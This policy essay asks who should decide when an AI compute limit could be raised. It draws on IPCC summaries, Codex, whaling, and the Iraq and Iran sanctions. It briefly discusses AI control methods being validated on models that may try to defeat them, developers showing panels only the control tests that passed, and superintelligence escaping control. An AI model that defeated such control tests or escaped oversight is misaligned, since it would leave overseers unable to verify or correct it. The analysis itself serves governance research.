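Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, found that the IPCC's policymaker summaries leaned towards more severe claims than its technical summaries in all six rounds of assessments, though within the ranges that the IPCC accepts. The policymaker summaries ought to have been milder if governments mainly diluted the science. The study used AI models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims, some from the technical and policymaker summaries and others from those summaries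 and newspapers, and to score each pair from −2 (much milder than the source) to +2 (much more severe).

The effect is small. In *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, Pielke puts the average shift at 4% to 13% of the maximum, or about a quarter of a point at most. Pielke, a critic of the IPCC, welcomes the result but calls it preliminary. The study also cannot separate the governments' edits from the authors', because both happen between the two documents. It compares matching claims, so it presumably misses any that governments deleted. The summaries could therefore leave out claims that some governments dislike and still slightly exaggerate those that remain.

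Supporters of line-by-line approval usually argue that it binds governments to the result, since a minister cannot easily dismiss a sentence that the ministry's own delegate approved. For this reason, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues wanted the UN's AI panel to involve governments in a similar way, though they admitted that political interests could dilute the findings. Governments can still approve a text without agreeing to act on it. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, but that December the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the same report.

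Under an AI treaty, the wording of an expert report would have legal effect, so governments would be much more tempted to edit it. If the compute limit rose once a panel reported that control methods worked at 10²⁵ FLOP, and every government had to approve the report, one government could keep the limit in place by striking out that sentence. A government could also offer to accept the sentence if the others dropped an awkward caveat, such as that the methods had worked only on models that were not trying to defeat them. It would be safer for governments to approve the panel's question in advance and have no say over its answer.

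### A vote on a pig drug

Ractopamine is a drug added to feed to make pigs and cattle leaner. In July 2012 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards for the UN, voted on how much of the drug could safely remain in meat. It adopted the limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions, according to the WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*. If one supporter had voted against the limits, the vote would have been tied and they would have failed.

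Pig Progress' *Codex approves standard for ractopamine use in pigs and cattle* reports that the Codex Commission's independent expert committee found the proposed ractopamine limits safe in 2004, 2006 and 2010. The 2010 review followed a request to consider new data from China, which opposed the limits. By 2012 the limits had come before the Commission five times.

The Codex votes on ractopamine limits were about trade as much as safety. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* points out that the World Trade Organization uses Codex standards as a benchmark, so a limit would help meat exporters challenge other countries' bans. The United States, Brazil and Canada stood to gain. The European Union prohibits growth-promoting drugs, and its farm ministers deplored the adoption of the limits by a simple majority, according to Agence Europe's *Council concerned at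 authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012).

The science was also disputed. The Codex experts had based their safe dose partly on a trial in six healthy men, and in 2009 the EU's food safety authority concluded that this was too little evidence to set one. That objection needed an answer from other toxicologists, which a vote among trade delegations could not provide. The vote also settled little in practice, since the EU, China and Russia went on refusing meat from treated animals. A two-vote majority to raise an AI limit might be no more persuasive to the governments that lost.

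### Does a political vote make a finding wrong?

The Codex experts' finding on ractopamine was the same in 2012, when the limits passed, as in the earlier years when they failed to pass, so if it was correct in 2012, it was correct before. The vote was political, but the evidence on whether ractopamine is safe is in the toxicology. At the OPCW, the divided vote was about who could investigate, and it came before any of the findings. How states voted in The Hague in 2018 should have no bearing on who dropped a cylinder on Kafr Zeita two years earlier.

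Unanimous agreement can also mislead. The IAEA's Board dealt with the cases of South Korea and Egypt by endorsing a statement from its chairman, which avoided a vote and left open whether either state had breached its obligations. Every government also approved the IPCC summary from which figures were removed in 2014.

A useful test is whether a finding suits the governments that agreed to it. Saudi Arabia has repeatedly approved IPCC summaries that attribute global warming to fossil fuels. Presumably its delegates could find no good scientific objection, so the approval is strong evidence for those sentences. It is not evidence for or against the sentences that were removed at the request of Saudi Arabia and others.

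Measuring how far votes follow alliances is difficult, because allies may also honestly agree. In the OPCW's roll calls of June 2018, for example, 18 governments voted for all five amendments to Britain's proposal. Fifteen of them then voted against the proposal itself, and none voted for it. They were clearly voting as a bloc, but governments that sincerely thought the proposal illegal would have voted the same way. To tell the difference, a researcher would need votes between which the evidence changed but the alliances did not, or the reverse. The IAEA Board's rulings on Iran in June 2025 and September 2026, both of which Russia and China opposed, have the same limitation.

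Economists have had more success measuring what governments will pay for influence. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker compared the foreign aid that countries received while they held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council with the aid they received in other years. American aid rose by 59% on average and UN aid by 8%, with larger increases in years of major crises. The Security Council is openly political, and the study measured aid rather than votes, so it shows only that a seat attracts more aid. A seat on a board that decided when companies could train larger AI models would probably attract money too.

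### Why AI would be harder

The companies that build advanced AI own much of the most recent data about it, and Pouget and colleagues warn that competition and conflicts of interest could bias what they share. Assad's government could obstruct a ruling by handing over nothing. Withholding everything would not help an AI developer that wanted a limit raised, because the limit would normally stay if the panel had no evidence. The developer would have to share some data, and it would be tempted to share only the favourable part.

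Suppose a company tests a control method that does not work, and each test has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If it runs 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The company could then show the panel only a passing test, without falsifying anything. Drafters could require companies to register every test before running it and to report every result, and could let the panel choose some of the tests. The panel would also need its own computing budget. If it had to borrow computers from the companies it was judging, those companies could influence it, as governments can when they control an inspectorate's funds.

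A country whose companies were behind might want the opposite ruling. It could keep quiet about a successful control method to keep the limit low while its companies caught up. Delegates might then argue about safety when they really disagreed about whose companies were ahead, much as they did over pork.

Rivalry between states gives at least one of them a reason to look for mistakes in expert findings, but they may lose that reason when they want the same result. The United States and China might both want to resume large training runs, for military reasons or because their economies had come to depend on them. Both would then have a reason to accept weak evidence that the control methods worked. No major power would want to find a flaw in that evidence, and the vote would probably be unanimous.

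## What has happened when a ban or sanction was to end once a condition was met?

Arms control treaties offer almost no precedent for a relaxation condition. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons, climate change and the ozone layer, and found none with criteria for ending the agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover a state that wants to leave early. The closest precedents are the ban on commercial whaling and the UN sanctions on Iraq and Iran. In each case governments imposed a restriction and wrote down, more or less clearly, how it might end.

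### A ban on whaling, subject to review

The International Whaling Commission, in which each member government has one vote, sets limits on the hunting of large whales. In 1982 it decided that the commercial limit for every stock would be zero from the 1985/86 season "and thereafter". The members agreed to keep this moratorium under review, "based upon the best scientific advice", and by 1990 at the latest to assess its effects on whale stocks and consider setting other limits.

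Members of the International Whaling Commission had promised to look at the evidence, but they did not specify what evidence would oblige them to lift the whaling ban. *The 'moratorium'*, the Commission's own history of the dispute, gives two of the reasons for the ban. Scientists were too uncertain about whale numbers to apply the existing rules, and governments disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. Better surveys could resolve the uncertainty about numbers but not the disagreement between governments.

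The Commission takes most decisions by simple majority, but changing a catch limit takes three-quarters of the members voting, according to Overheid.nl's *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst* (1946), the Dutch government's copy of the whaling convention. The moratorium passed by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions, and would have failed if two of its supporters had voted against it. Lifting it then required the same three-quarters majority. The words "and thereafter" kept the limit at zero by default, without any further vote. Without those words, the ban's supporters would have needed another three-quarters majority to extend it to later seasons.

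The Commission's Scientific Committee, which served as the fact-finder, spent more than eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure. This method uses past catches and survey estimates of a whale stock's size to calculate how many whales hunters could safely take from it. The scientists tested it on simulated populations. According to The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, the procedure would forbid hunting of any population below 54% of its original size and would set quotas that let populations climb above 70%. The committee's roughly 100 members backed it unanimously.

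At its 1993 meeting in Kyoto, the Commission declined to adopt it. Philip Hammond, the British biologist who chaired the committee, resigned as chair but stayed on as a member. He told the newspaper that the reasons were "nothing to do with science", and complained in his resignation letter that governments had treated unanimous advice "with contempt".

His complaint is easy to support. As Donovan and Hammond point out in *Scientific Committee Handbook*, the treaty requires changes to the whaling rules to be "based on scientific findings". But several governments in the majority would have opposed whaling however many whales there were. The UK Government's *The International Whaling Commission*, for example, rejects all whaling except limited hunting by aboriginal peoples for their own subsistence.

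But the scientists' method could show only how many whales a fleet might take without endangering a stock, not whether the fleet would stop at that number. Hammond himself said that governments still had to debate observers and humane killing before they could lift the ban. *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a letter to The Independent, added that nobody outside the committee had yet established that its simulations were right.

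The case for observers soon grew stronger. In the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994), members noted that the Soviet Union had significantly under-reported its catches, including substantial numbers of blue, humpback and right whales. The resolution accepted the scientists' method as the "main scientific component" of a future system. It listed the parts still missing, including an inspection scheme and a way to keep total catches within the limits, and barred using the method until the whole system was in the treaty's rules.

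Negotiators worked on the missing parts for twelve years. They discussed how many observers to put on ships, how to track vessels, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, and who would pay. In 2004 the Commission's chair proposed a package that would have limited commercial whaling to national waters for an initial period, perhaps five years. Some governments objected to its measures on animal welfare and compliance, and others objected to any link between finishing the system and lifting the ban. In 2005 Japan proposed its own version, which would have ended the moratorium. It needed 39 votes and received 23, with 29 against and 5 abstentions. The following year the working group reported an impasse, and the Commission planned no further work.

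Each account of the dispute therefore seems right for a different period. In 1994 the demand for inspection was reasonable, given what members had just learned about Soviet catches. By 2006 the design of a DNA register seems very unlikely to have been the real obstacle. Governments that wanted a permanent ban had no reason to finish the system, because the ban stayed in place while the system was unfinished.

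A simple majority could not change this. Herro's *Another close call for the whaling moratorium* reports that in June 2006 members voted by 33 to 32 for a declaration that the moratorium was "no longer necessary". Ending it would have taken 49 of those 65 votes. In 2018 Japan proposed reforms that included letting a simple majority set quotas, according to the Animal Welfare Institute's *IWC67 in Florianopolis, Brazil* (2018). Members rejected them by 41 votes to 27.

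The moratorium is still in force, but some of the countries it was meant to restrain have avoided it. Norway used its right to object and hunts commercially. Japan hunted for decades under a research exemption, which the International Court of Justice examined in a 2014 judgment. Japan left the Commission in 2019, resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, and said it would calculate its quotas by the Commission's method.

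### Iraq and the reverse veto

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the UN Security Council responded by banning almost all trade with Iraq. Substantive decisions by the fifteen-member Council need nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). In April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the Council set the terms for lifting the sanctions.

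*United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991) sets two tests for ending trade bans on Iraq. Under paragraph 22, the ban on Iraq's exports, mainly oil, would have "no further force or effect" once the Council had approved a compensation fund for Iraq's victims and agreed that Iraq had completed a list of disarmament steps. The steps required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and its nuclear weapons material, and to accept long-term monitoring. Under paragraph 21, the Council would review the ban on sales to Iraq every sixty days in the light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices", including whether it had obeyed all the relevant resolutions.

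Paragraph 22 is far more specific than the whaling ban's promise of a review. The drafters seem to have expected quick results, since they wanted a plan under which Iraq would hand over its chemical and biological weapons within 45 days of the Council's approval. A new UN Special Commission would inspect those weapons and the missiles, and the IAEA would deal with nuclear material, but neither body could end the sanctions. The ban on Iraqi exports stayed until there was "Council agreement", so any permanent member could keep it in place even if the other fourteen members and all the inspectors were satisfied.

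Lawyers call this power a reverse veto, because it stops the Council from ending an existing measure rather than from taking a new one. *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith, 2015) takes the term from a 1993 article by the international lawyer David Caron. The power benefits whichever permanent member most favors the existing measure. MERIP's *Security Council Conflicts Over Sanctions* (1995) quotes the legal scholar Ian Johnstone, who observed that all five permanent members had to agree that the objectives had been met "as defined by each of them".

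By the mid-1990s, Security Council members disagreed about what Iraq had to do before sanctions could be lifted. Russia, France and China thought Iraq was close to meeting the terms of paragraph 22 of Resolution 687. The United States and Britain insisted that Iraq first comply with every relevant resolution, which in some members' view included one on its treatment of its own people. American officials acknowledged that they did not expect the Iraqi government to survive if it met that demand. France and Russia had interests of their own, as both were already discussing new oil fields with Iraq, which also owed Russia a lot of money.

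The inspectors could not settle the argument. Their head, Rolf Ekeus, reported that the monitoring system was in place and being tested, but he doubted that Iraq had told the whole truth about its past biological and chemical programmes. According to MERIP, each side claimed that his findings supported it. He was right to doubt Iraq, which did not admit until 1995 that it had made biological weapons.

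In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State, said that the United States disagreed with countries that wanted to lift sanctions once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons, and that Iraq must also prove its "peaceful intentions", as The Independent reported. In its *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1997), the Government of Iraq protested that this contradicted paragraph 22. Iraq had a good case on the wording, since the paragraph mentions disarmament and compensation but not intentions. This made no difference, because no provision obliged a permanent member to agree that the steps were complete.

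Albright's speech also weakened Iraq's reason to cooperate. A government that expects sanctions to continue whatever it does gains little by admitting inspectors to its military sites. Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998, and the inspectors left that December, shortly before American and British air strikes. A year later the Council offered to suspend the sanctions for 120 days at a time if Iraq cooperated with a new inspectorate. Each extension would have needed another Council decision, so one permanent member could still have brought the sanctions back by vetoing it. Iraq rejected the offer.

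After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched Iraq and judged that the country had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The group found no credible sign that Iraq had made any since. In PBS's *Report Shows No WMD in Iraq*, the group's head, Charles Duelfer, says Iraq's banned weapons had "essentially" been destroyed since the 1991 war.

For at least the later years, then, keeping the sanctions looks like a false refusal, though Iraq was largely to blame for it. The resolution required destruction under international supervision, but Iraq destroyed weapons in secret, which met the purpose of the condition and ruined the evidence that it had done so. The Survey Group also concluded that Saddam Hussein meant to resume making chemical weapons once the sanctions ended, so the American worry about his intentions was sound, even though it was not part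 of the test for lifting the export ban.

The Council never ruled that Iraq had met the condition. It lifted the sanctions in May 2003, according to a chronology from Uppsala University, because the invasion had removed the government they targeted. They had lasted almost thirteen years. Gordon (2024) lists malnutrition, deaths, inadequate medical care and the disappearance of the middle class among their effects, and names the reverse veto as one of the procedures that made them so damaging.

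*A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq* (Oette, 2002) describes how the Council then turned away from sanctions without an end date. In 2001, for example, it imposed some sanctions on Liberia for one year, so that governments that wanted to continue them would have to win a new vote. As another remedy, Caron had suggested letting a large majority of the Council end a measure without the consent of every permanent member.

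### Iran and relief without a vote

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal took the reverse veto into account. Iran would limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions that the Council had imposed between 2006 and 2010. Iran needed assurance that the United States could not hold up the relief once Iran had met its commitments, and Western governments did not want Russia and China to be able to protect Iran if it later cheated.

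Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted in July 2015, used a different mechanism for each problem. The six earlier resolutions would end as soon as the IAEA's Director General reported that Iran had taken specified steps. Iran removed most of its centrifuges, sent most of its enriched uranium abroad and disabled the core of a reactor at Arak. The Director General reported this on 16 January 2016, and the sanctions ended the same day without a vote.

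The Council had used similar clauses before, and Galbraith describes two of them. A 1995 resolution ended sanctions a fixed time after the UN Secretary-General reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed a peace agreement. A 1999 resolution would have ended sanctions on the Taliban if the Secretary-General reported that they had handed over Osama bin Laden for trial. Both conditions were events that anyone could recognise. The conditions for Iran needed inspectors to check them, but the inspectors could do so by counting or measuring.

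Because sanctions relief did not require a vote, much more depended on the IAEA's reports, and this affected how governments treated the agency's work. The agency had been investigating for years whether Iran had once worked on a nuclear weapon. In October 2015 Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, said that Iran would not alter the Arak reactor or ship out its uranium until the agency closed that investigation. Under a timetable agreed alongside the deal, the Director General delivered a "final assessment" on 2 December, which concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003. Thirteen days later the Board of Governors declared the matter closed, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) recounts. The inspectors do not seem to have softened their finding, but governments had set the deadline for it and wanted the investigation closed.

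Later relief under the Iran nuclear deal was due on a fixed date, or sooner if inspectors made a particular finding. UN restrictions on Iran's missile programme, for instance, would end in October 2023, eight years after the deal took effect, or earlier if the IAEA reached its favourable "broader conclusion" about Iran, which it never did. By 2023 Iran had been exceeding the deal's nuclear limits for four years, but the restrictions still lapsed on schedule, because the finding could only have brought relief forward. If the drafters had required both the date and the finding, the restrictions would have stayed.

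### The snapback

Any state in the deal could notify the Security Council of what it "believes" to be significant non-performance of Iran's commitments. The old sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto continued relief. Diplomats called this procedure "snapback". A 2020 commentary in Foreign Policy described the resolution containing it as flawed and convoluted but "ingenious".

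The drafters had reversed the default outcome. Normally a government that wants sanctions must collect nine votes and avoid a veto, but under the snapback the governments that opposed sanctions had to meet that requirement. Galbraith thinks the Iran deal needed a trigger this easy to use, because governments unsure about lifting sanctions would agree more readily if they could undo the decision alone. She would usually prefer a higher threshold, since the accused has little protection when one state can act on its own belief.

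The first attempt to use the snapback failed because of a dispute over who was entitled to use it. President Trump had withdrawn the United States from the deal in May 2018, when Iran was still complying. In August 2020 his administration claimed that the United States was still a participant under the resolution and could restore the sanctions. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed, and the Council proceeded as if it had received no valid notice.

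France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had stayed in the deal, gave notice on 28 August 2025. Their right to use the snapback would expire with the resolution on 18 October. They had offered to support an extension if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, dealt with concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. The British representative told the Council that Iran had not done so.

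South Korea, which held the UN Security Council's presidency, put forward the required resolution to continue sanctions relief for Iran but abstained on it. On 19 September, only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted in favour, while nine members voted against and Guyana also abstained (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the relief to allow more time for diplomacy. This proposal also failed by 4 votes to 9, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

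If the same fifteen governments had held the same views under the Council's ordinary procedure, Iran would have kept its relief. The nine opponents of relief would have had exactly enough votes to pass new sanctions, but Russia or China could have vetoed them. The snapback reversed the result because it required the supporters of relief, instead of its opponents, to get the Council to act.

Russia, China and Iran did not accept the outcome. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* reports that Russia's delegate saw "no legal or political or procedural reasons" for the snapback and accused the three European governments of persistently violating the deal themselves. China's delegate blamed the American withdrawal, which he said had left Iran no choice but to reduce its compliance. In the United Nations' *UN / Iran Snapback*,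 Iran's ambassador called the action "unlawful" and said Iran had no obligation to implement it. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification from a participant that believed Iran was in significant breach.

Britain read the text correctly. The three governments were still participants, and IAEA reports gave them ample grounds for their belief. A procedural objection is harder to dismiss. Galbraith explains that the deal called for a state to go through a dispute procedure of up to 35 days before notifying the Council. The Europeans had invoked that procedure in January 2020, but the Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that any government had acted under it afterwards. But the resolution itself does not clearly require this procedure before a state gives notice.

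Iran's complaint about the American withdrawal also has some merit. The US government itself has said that the deal allowed Iran to stop meeting its commitments after the United States reimposed sanctions. But the snapback depended on whether a participant believed Iran was failing to meet its commitments, and it had no exception for a state responding to another's breach.

Governments now disagree about what the law is. Iran, Russia and China declared that Resolution 2231 had expired as planned in October 2025, ending all the sanctions. The following month, the IAEA's Board asked for reports on how Iran was carrying out the restored resolutions. If governments disagreed in the same way about a compute limit, developers in some countries would treat it as binding, while developers in others would train larger models and insist that they were obeying the treaty.

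### Where governments apply pressure

| Measure | What had to happen | Fact-finder | Decider | Default outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling moratorium | Review on scientific advice, with no stated test | Scientific Committee | Three-quarters of members voting | Ban stays | Still in force |
| Ban on Iraq's exports | Disarmament and a compensation fund | UN Special Commission and IAEA | Security Council, with vetoes | Ban stays | Lifted in 2003, after an invasion |
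| First relief for Iran | Listed nuclear steps | IAEA | None, since the report was enough | Sanctions stay | Relief in January 2016 |
| End of missile restrictions on Iran | A date, or an earlier IAEA conclusion | IAEA | None | Restrictions end on the date | Ended in October 2023 |
| Snapback on Iran | A participant's belief in a significant breach | Each participant for itself | That participant, unless the Council votes to continue relief | Sanctions return after 30 days | Sanctions restored in September 2025, but disputed |

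Three cases are too few to prove a rule, but where lifting a restriction required a new vote, the governments able to block that vote controlled the outcome. They could also add requirements later. The Whaling Commission had promised to act on scientific advice, then also required an inspection scheme. The United States added a requirement of peaceful intentions to a test about weapons. Some of the additions were sensible, but in neither case could the other side make the blocking governments specify what would be enough. The draft by Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China the same power over a compute limit.

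Where a report was enough to trigger relief, no government could delay that relief after the inspectors had verified the steps. Pressure came before the report instead, as when Iran demanded an end to the weapons investigation. An AI panel whose finding automatically raised a compute limit should expect similar pressure, which could affect its finding more easily because the panel would be forecasting rather than counting centrifuges.

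Drafters might pair such a report with a snapback, so that any major power could restore the old limit if the panel turned out to be wrong, but they would need to change the thirty-day delay. Galbraith warns that if a measure ends some time after a state gives notice, the parties may rush to use the time that remains. Thirty days made little difference to sanctions that had been lifted for nearly ten years. But a large cluster of chips needs less than two weeks for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, so a developer who learned that the limit was about to return could complete two such runs first.

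## Should each major power have a veto?

Governments that could block a vote kept the whaling ban and the sanctions on Iraq in place for years. Scher and colleagues propose an AI agreement that would give the United States and China this power over nearly every decision. A veto over raising the compute limit is fairly easy to defend, but it is harder to justify letting a government veto a lower limit or a finding that it has cheated.

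### Why the United States and China would want one

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused advanced AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They estimate that if both countries paused but nobody restrained the rest, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. An agreement therefore needs both countries to join and to use their influence over the rest. In their notes to Article III, Scher and colleagues add that powerful states will join only if membership suits their security and economic interests. A government would hesitate to join if others could outvote it on the size of its own training runs.

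The United States and China have both rejected international rulings that affected their security. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had acted unlawfully by arming rebels in Nicaragua and laying mines near its ports. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and later that year it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016 an arbitration tribunal ruled against China's sweeping claims in the South China Sea. China had refused to take part, and it declared the ruling void.

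However, both governments had earlier accepted, with exceptions, the arrangements that gave these judges jurisdiction. A major power may therefore sign a treaty that allows decisions against it, and then ignore those decisions. A formal veto would at least prevent such public defiance, which might tempt other members to stop complying too.

A veto can also make governments more willing to delegate. Scher and colleagues want the technical body to act quickly but would let either government cancel what it does. Without that power, both governments would probably insist on approving every change in advance.

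The most direct safety argument for a veto compares it to the rule that two officers must each turn a key to launch a nuclear missile. If an American company announced that it could control models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, Chinese scientists would have strong reason to look for flaws in the evidence, and their government could keep the limit in place until they had no objections left. A veto offers no such protection if both governments are eager to resume training, because neither will use it.

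Finke mentions a physical veto, in which members hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any member could halt development by withholding its key. This would work even against a government that ignored the treaty. Finke hopes for such a system but plans for an agreement without one.

### What vetoes did after Iran's referral

The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026. The next day, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) reported that China and Russia had again rejected the legitimacy of the Council's Iran sanctions committee, effectively blocking its work.

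On 17 September the UN Security Council voted on whether to extend the mandate of a panel of experts on the Iran sanctions for another year. Eleven of the fifteen members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the proposal, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Euronews' *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that Somalia and Pakistan abstained.

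Russia repeated its view that the resolution behind the meeting had expired, and France replied that the snapback had restored both the sanctions and the panel. The United States accused Russia and China of trying to stifle reports that implicated their own support for "rogue regimes". The panel lost its mandate, whether the two governments used their vetoes to stop an investigation into themselves or acted on a legal opinion that most of the Council did not share.

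The snapback had restored the sanctions without a vote, but extending the panel required one. Governments that regard the sanctions as binding now lack the experts who were meant to report on compliance. Something similar could happen under the draft by Scher and colleagues, because either country could cripple the inspectorate by refusing to agree on a budget or a Director-General, without disputing any of the inspectors' findings.

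Since 2022, the UN General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate it. *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (Global Issues, 2026) describes the debate on 1 October, in which China's delegate blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal and on two rounds of strikes against Iran during negotiations. The Assembly can make governments defend a veto in public, but it cannot override one.

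The Security Council took up the referral on 27 October, when IAEA head Rafael Grossi urged Iran to admit inspectors without further delay. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that observers saw the referral as largely symbolic because China and Russia could veto any sanctions.

The same five countries held vetoes in 2006, when the Board last reported Iran to the Council. The Council then ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed a series of sanctions when it did not comply, according to the Arms Control Association. A body can therefore act even when some members hold vetoes, but whether it does depends largely on relations among those members. An AI agreement meant to last for decades would have to keep working when those relations are poor.

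### Selling a veto, and lacking one

A government can also use a veto to obtain something unrelated. In January 1997 China vetoed a plan to send 155 military observers to Guatemala, which had diplomatic relations with Taiwan. China said it supported the peace process that the observers would monitor. Ten days later it let the mission go ahead, reportedly after Guatemala agreed to stop backing Taiwan's bid to join the UN. A veto over the training of advanced AI would let a government demand much larger concessions.

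Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, so an AI agreement could hardly work without monitoring the factories there. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan follow the agreement without signing it, as it already does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This would leave Taiwan in the uncomfortable position of following rules that China could veto, without having a veto itself.

Other countries would have to bargain for a seat on the Executive Council. Scher and colleagues expect negotiators to settle the membership according to each country's advantages, such as its power or its control over part of the chip supply. A poor country with no chip industry has little to offer, though a superintelligence that escaped control would endanger its people as much as anyone else's. But giving every country at risk a veto would not work, because with more than 190 vetoes the limit would probably never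 change.

### Raising the limit, lowering it and finding a breach

A government that wrongly vetoes a higher limit causes a false refusal, which the others can keep trying to reverse. The two-key argument applies fully here because the danger is a premature clearance. A government with a veto could still demand too much for its consent, or hold out so long that another major power gives up on the agreement. For anyone who thinks a false clearance might be irreversible, these risks are probably worth accepting.

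A government that can veto lowering the limit can keep everybody exposed to a danger the others want to reduce. The draft by Scher and colleagues has this problem even for a single training run. If monitoring finds worrying capabilities or behaviour, the technical body may order a pause until it considers the run safe, but each member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions. Read literally, this lets the US government overrule a pause at an American laboratory. The Chinese inspector who approved the run at the start has no stated power to stop it later.

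The best reason to let each major power veto a stricter limit is that a rival might push for one just to slow down whoever is ahead. This fear is reasonable, but a right of appeal would address most of it if the other side had to justify the change by a deadline. The stricter limit could apply during the appeal.

The two-key argument fails for breach findings, because the accused government may itself hold a veto. That government still needs protection from false findings, which could lead to sanctions or, under Scher and colleagues' draft, military strikes. On a council of two, removing the accused member's vote would leave its accuser as the only judge, so the council would need more members or an independent panel would have to make the finding.

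Governments could also give up their vetoes over findings of fact and keep them over the response, especially the use of force. This is roughly how Iran's case has worked. The IAEA's Board could find a breach by majority vote even though the Security Council was too divided to act on it, and governments can cite the finding when they impose their own sanctions. It is less clear that the United States or China would accept such a finding about itself. The IAEA's example gives little reason to expect that they would, because the five recognised nuclear powers let it inspect only facilities they have volunteered.

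### Leaving as a veto

A government without a formal veto can still threaten to withdraw. Finke would let a member leave on four months' notice if it declared that extraordinary events had made this necessary. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the notice period at twelve months.

Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, until then far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest builders need about four months, so a member that gave notice at once would be free to respond when the data centre was ready. With a twelve-month notice period, the outsider could have an eight-month start. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements that Finke cites.

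Finke's calculation assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's build-up. Scher and colleagues would try to do both, with chip tracking, export controls and, as a last resort, sabotage. If these worked, members would have less need to leave quickly, and a longer notice period would give other members more time to talk a government out of leaving.

The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty suggests that the wording of a withdrawal clause does little to restrain a determined government. The 1972 treaty limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, and either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states, and the treaty ended the following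 June. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake, but the United States did not need Russia to agree that the events were extraordinary.

North Korea used a similar clause in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended it in June, with one day of the notice period left. In January 2003 it declared the suspension over and said it would be out of the treaty the next day. Finke notes that the UN does not recognise this withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Drafters of an AI treaty could close this gap by requiring a government that suspends its notice to give the full notice again if it later decides to leave.

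The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's six-month notice period made little difference, because the United States needed years to build missile defences. A country that leaves an AI agreement may already have its chips and data centres, and could complete a large training run within weeks of the notice expiring. The other parties would have to use the notice period to persuade it to stay or prepare for its departure.

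This kind of veto belongs mainly to major powers. Under Article I of the draft by Scher and colleagues, only members may own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The members might enforce that rule against a small country that left, but hardly against the United States or China.

Leaving also helps only a government that wants fewer restrictions, by freeing it from a limit it considers too low or from obligations it is accused of breaching. It does not help a government that thinks the others are about to raise the limit too soon, because they can still raise it after that government has left. A cautious government could threaten to leave and join the race, but few would believe the threat if it had spent years warning against a race. An impatient major power therefore has a kind of veto whatever the treaty says, but a cautious one has a veto only if the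 treaty grants it. This seems the best argument for including a veto over raising the limit and leaving out the other two.

### What governments have said

Governments have so far talked more about principles for controlling AI than about who would make decisions. Aguirre recounts that at the UN in September 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address, and the presidents of France and Finland pressed for stronger controls. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Common standards would provide better evidence for decisions, but governments would still have to choose who makes them.

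President Trump was continuing an existing policy when he rejected any international scheme to govern AI that week. A year earlier, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to exert centralised control over AI. Because the administration objects to international control itself, offering it a veto might not change its position.

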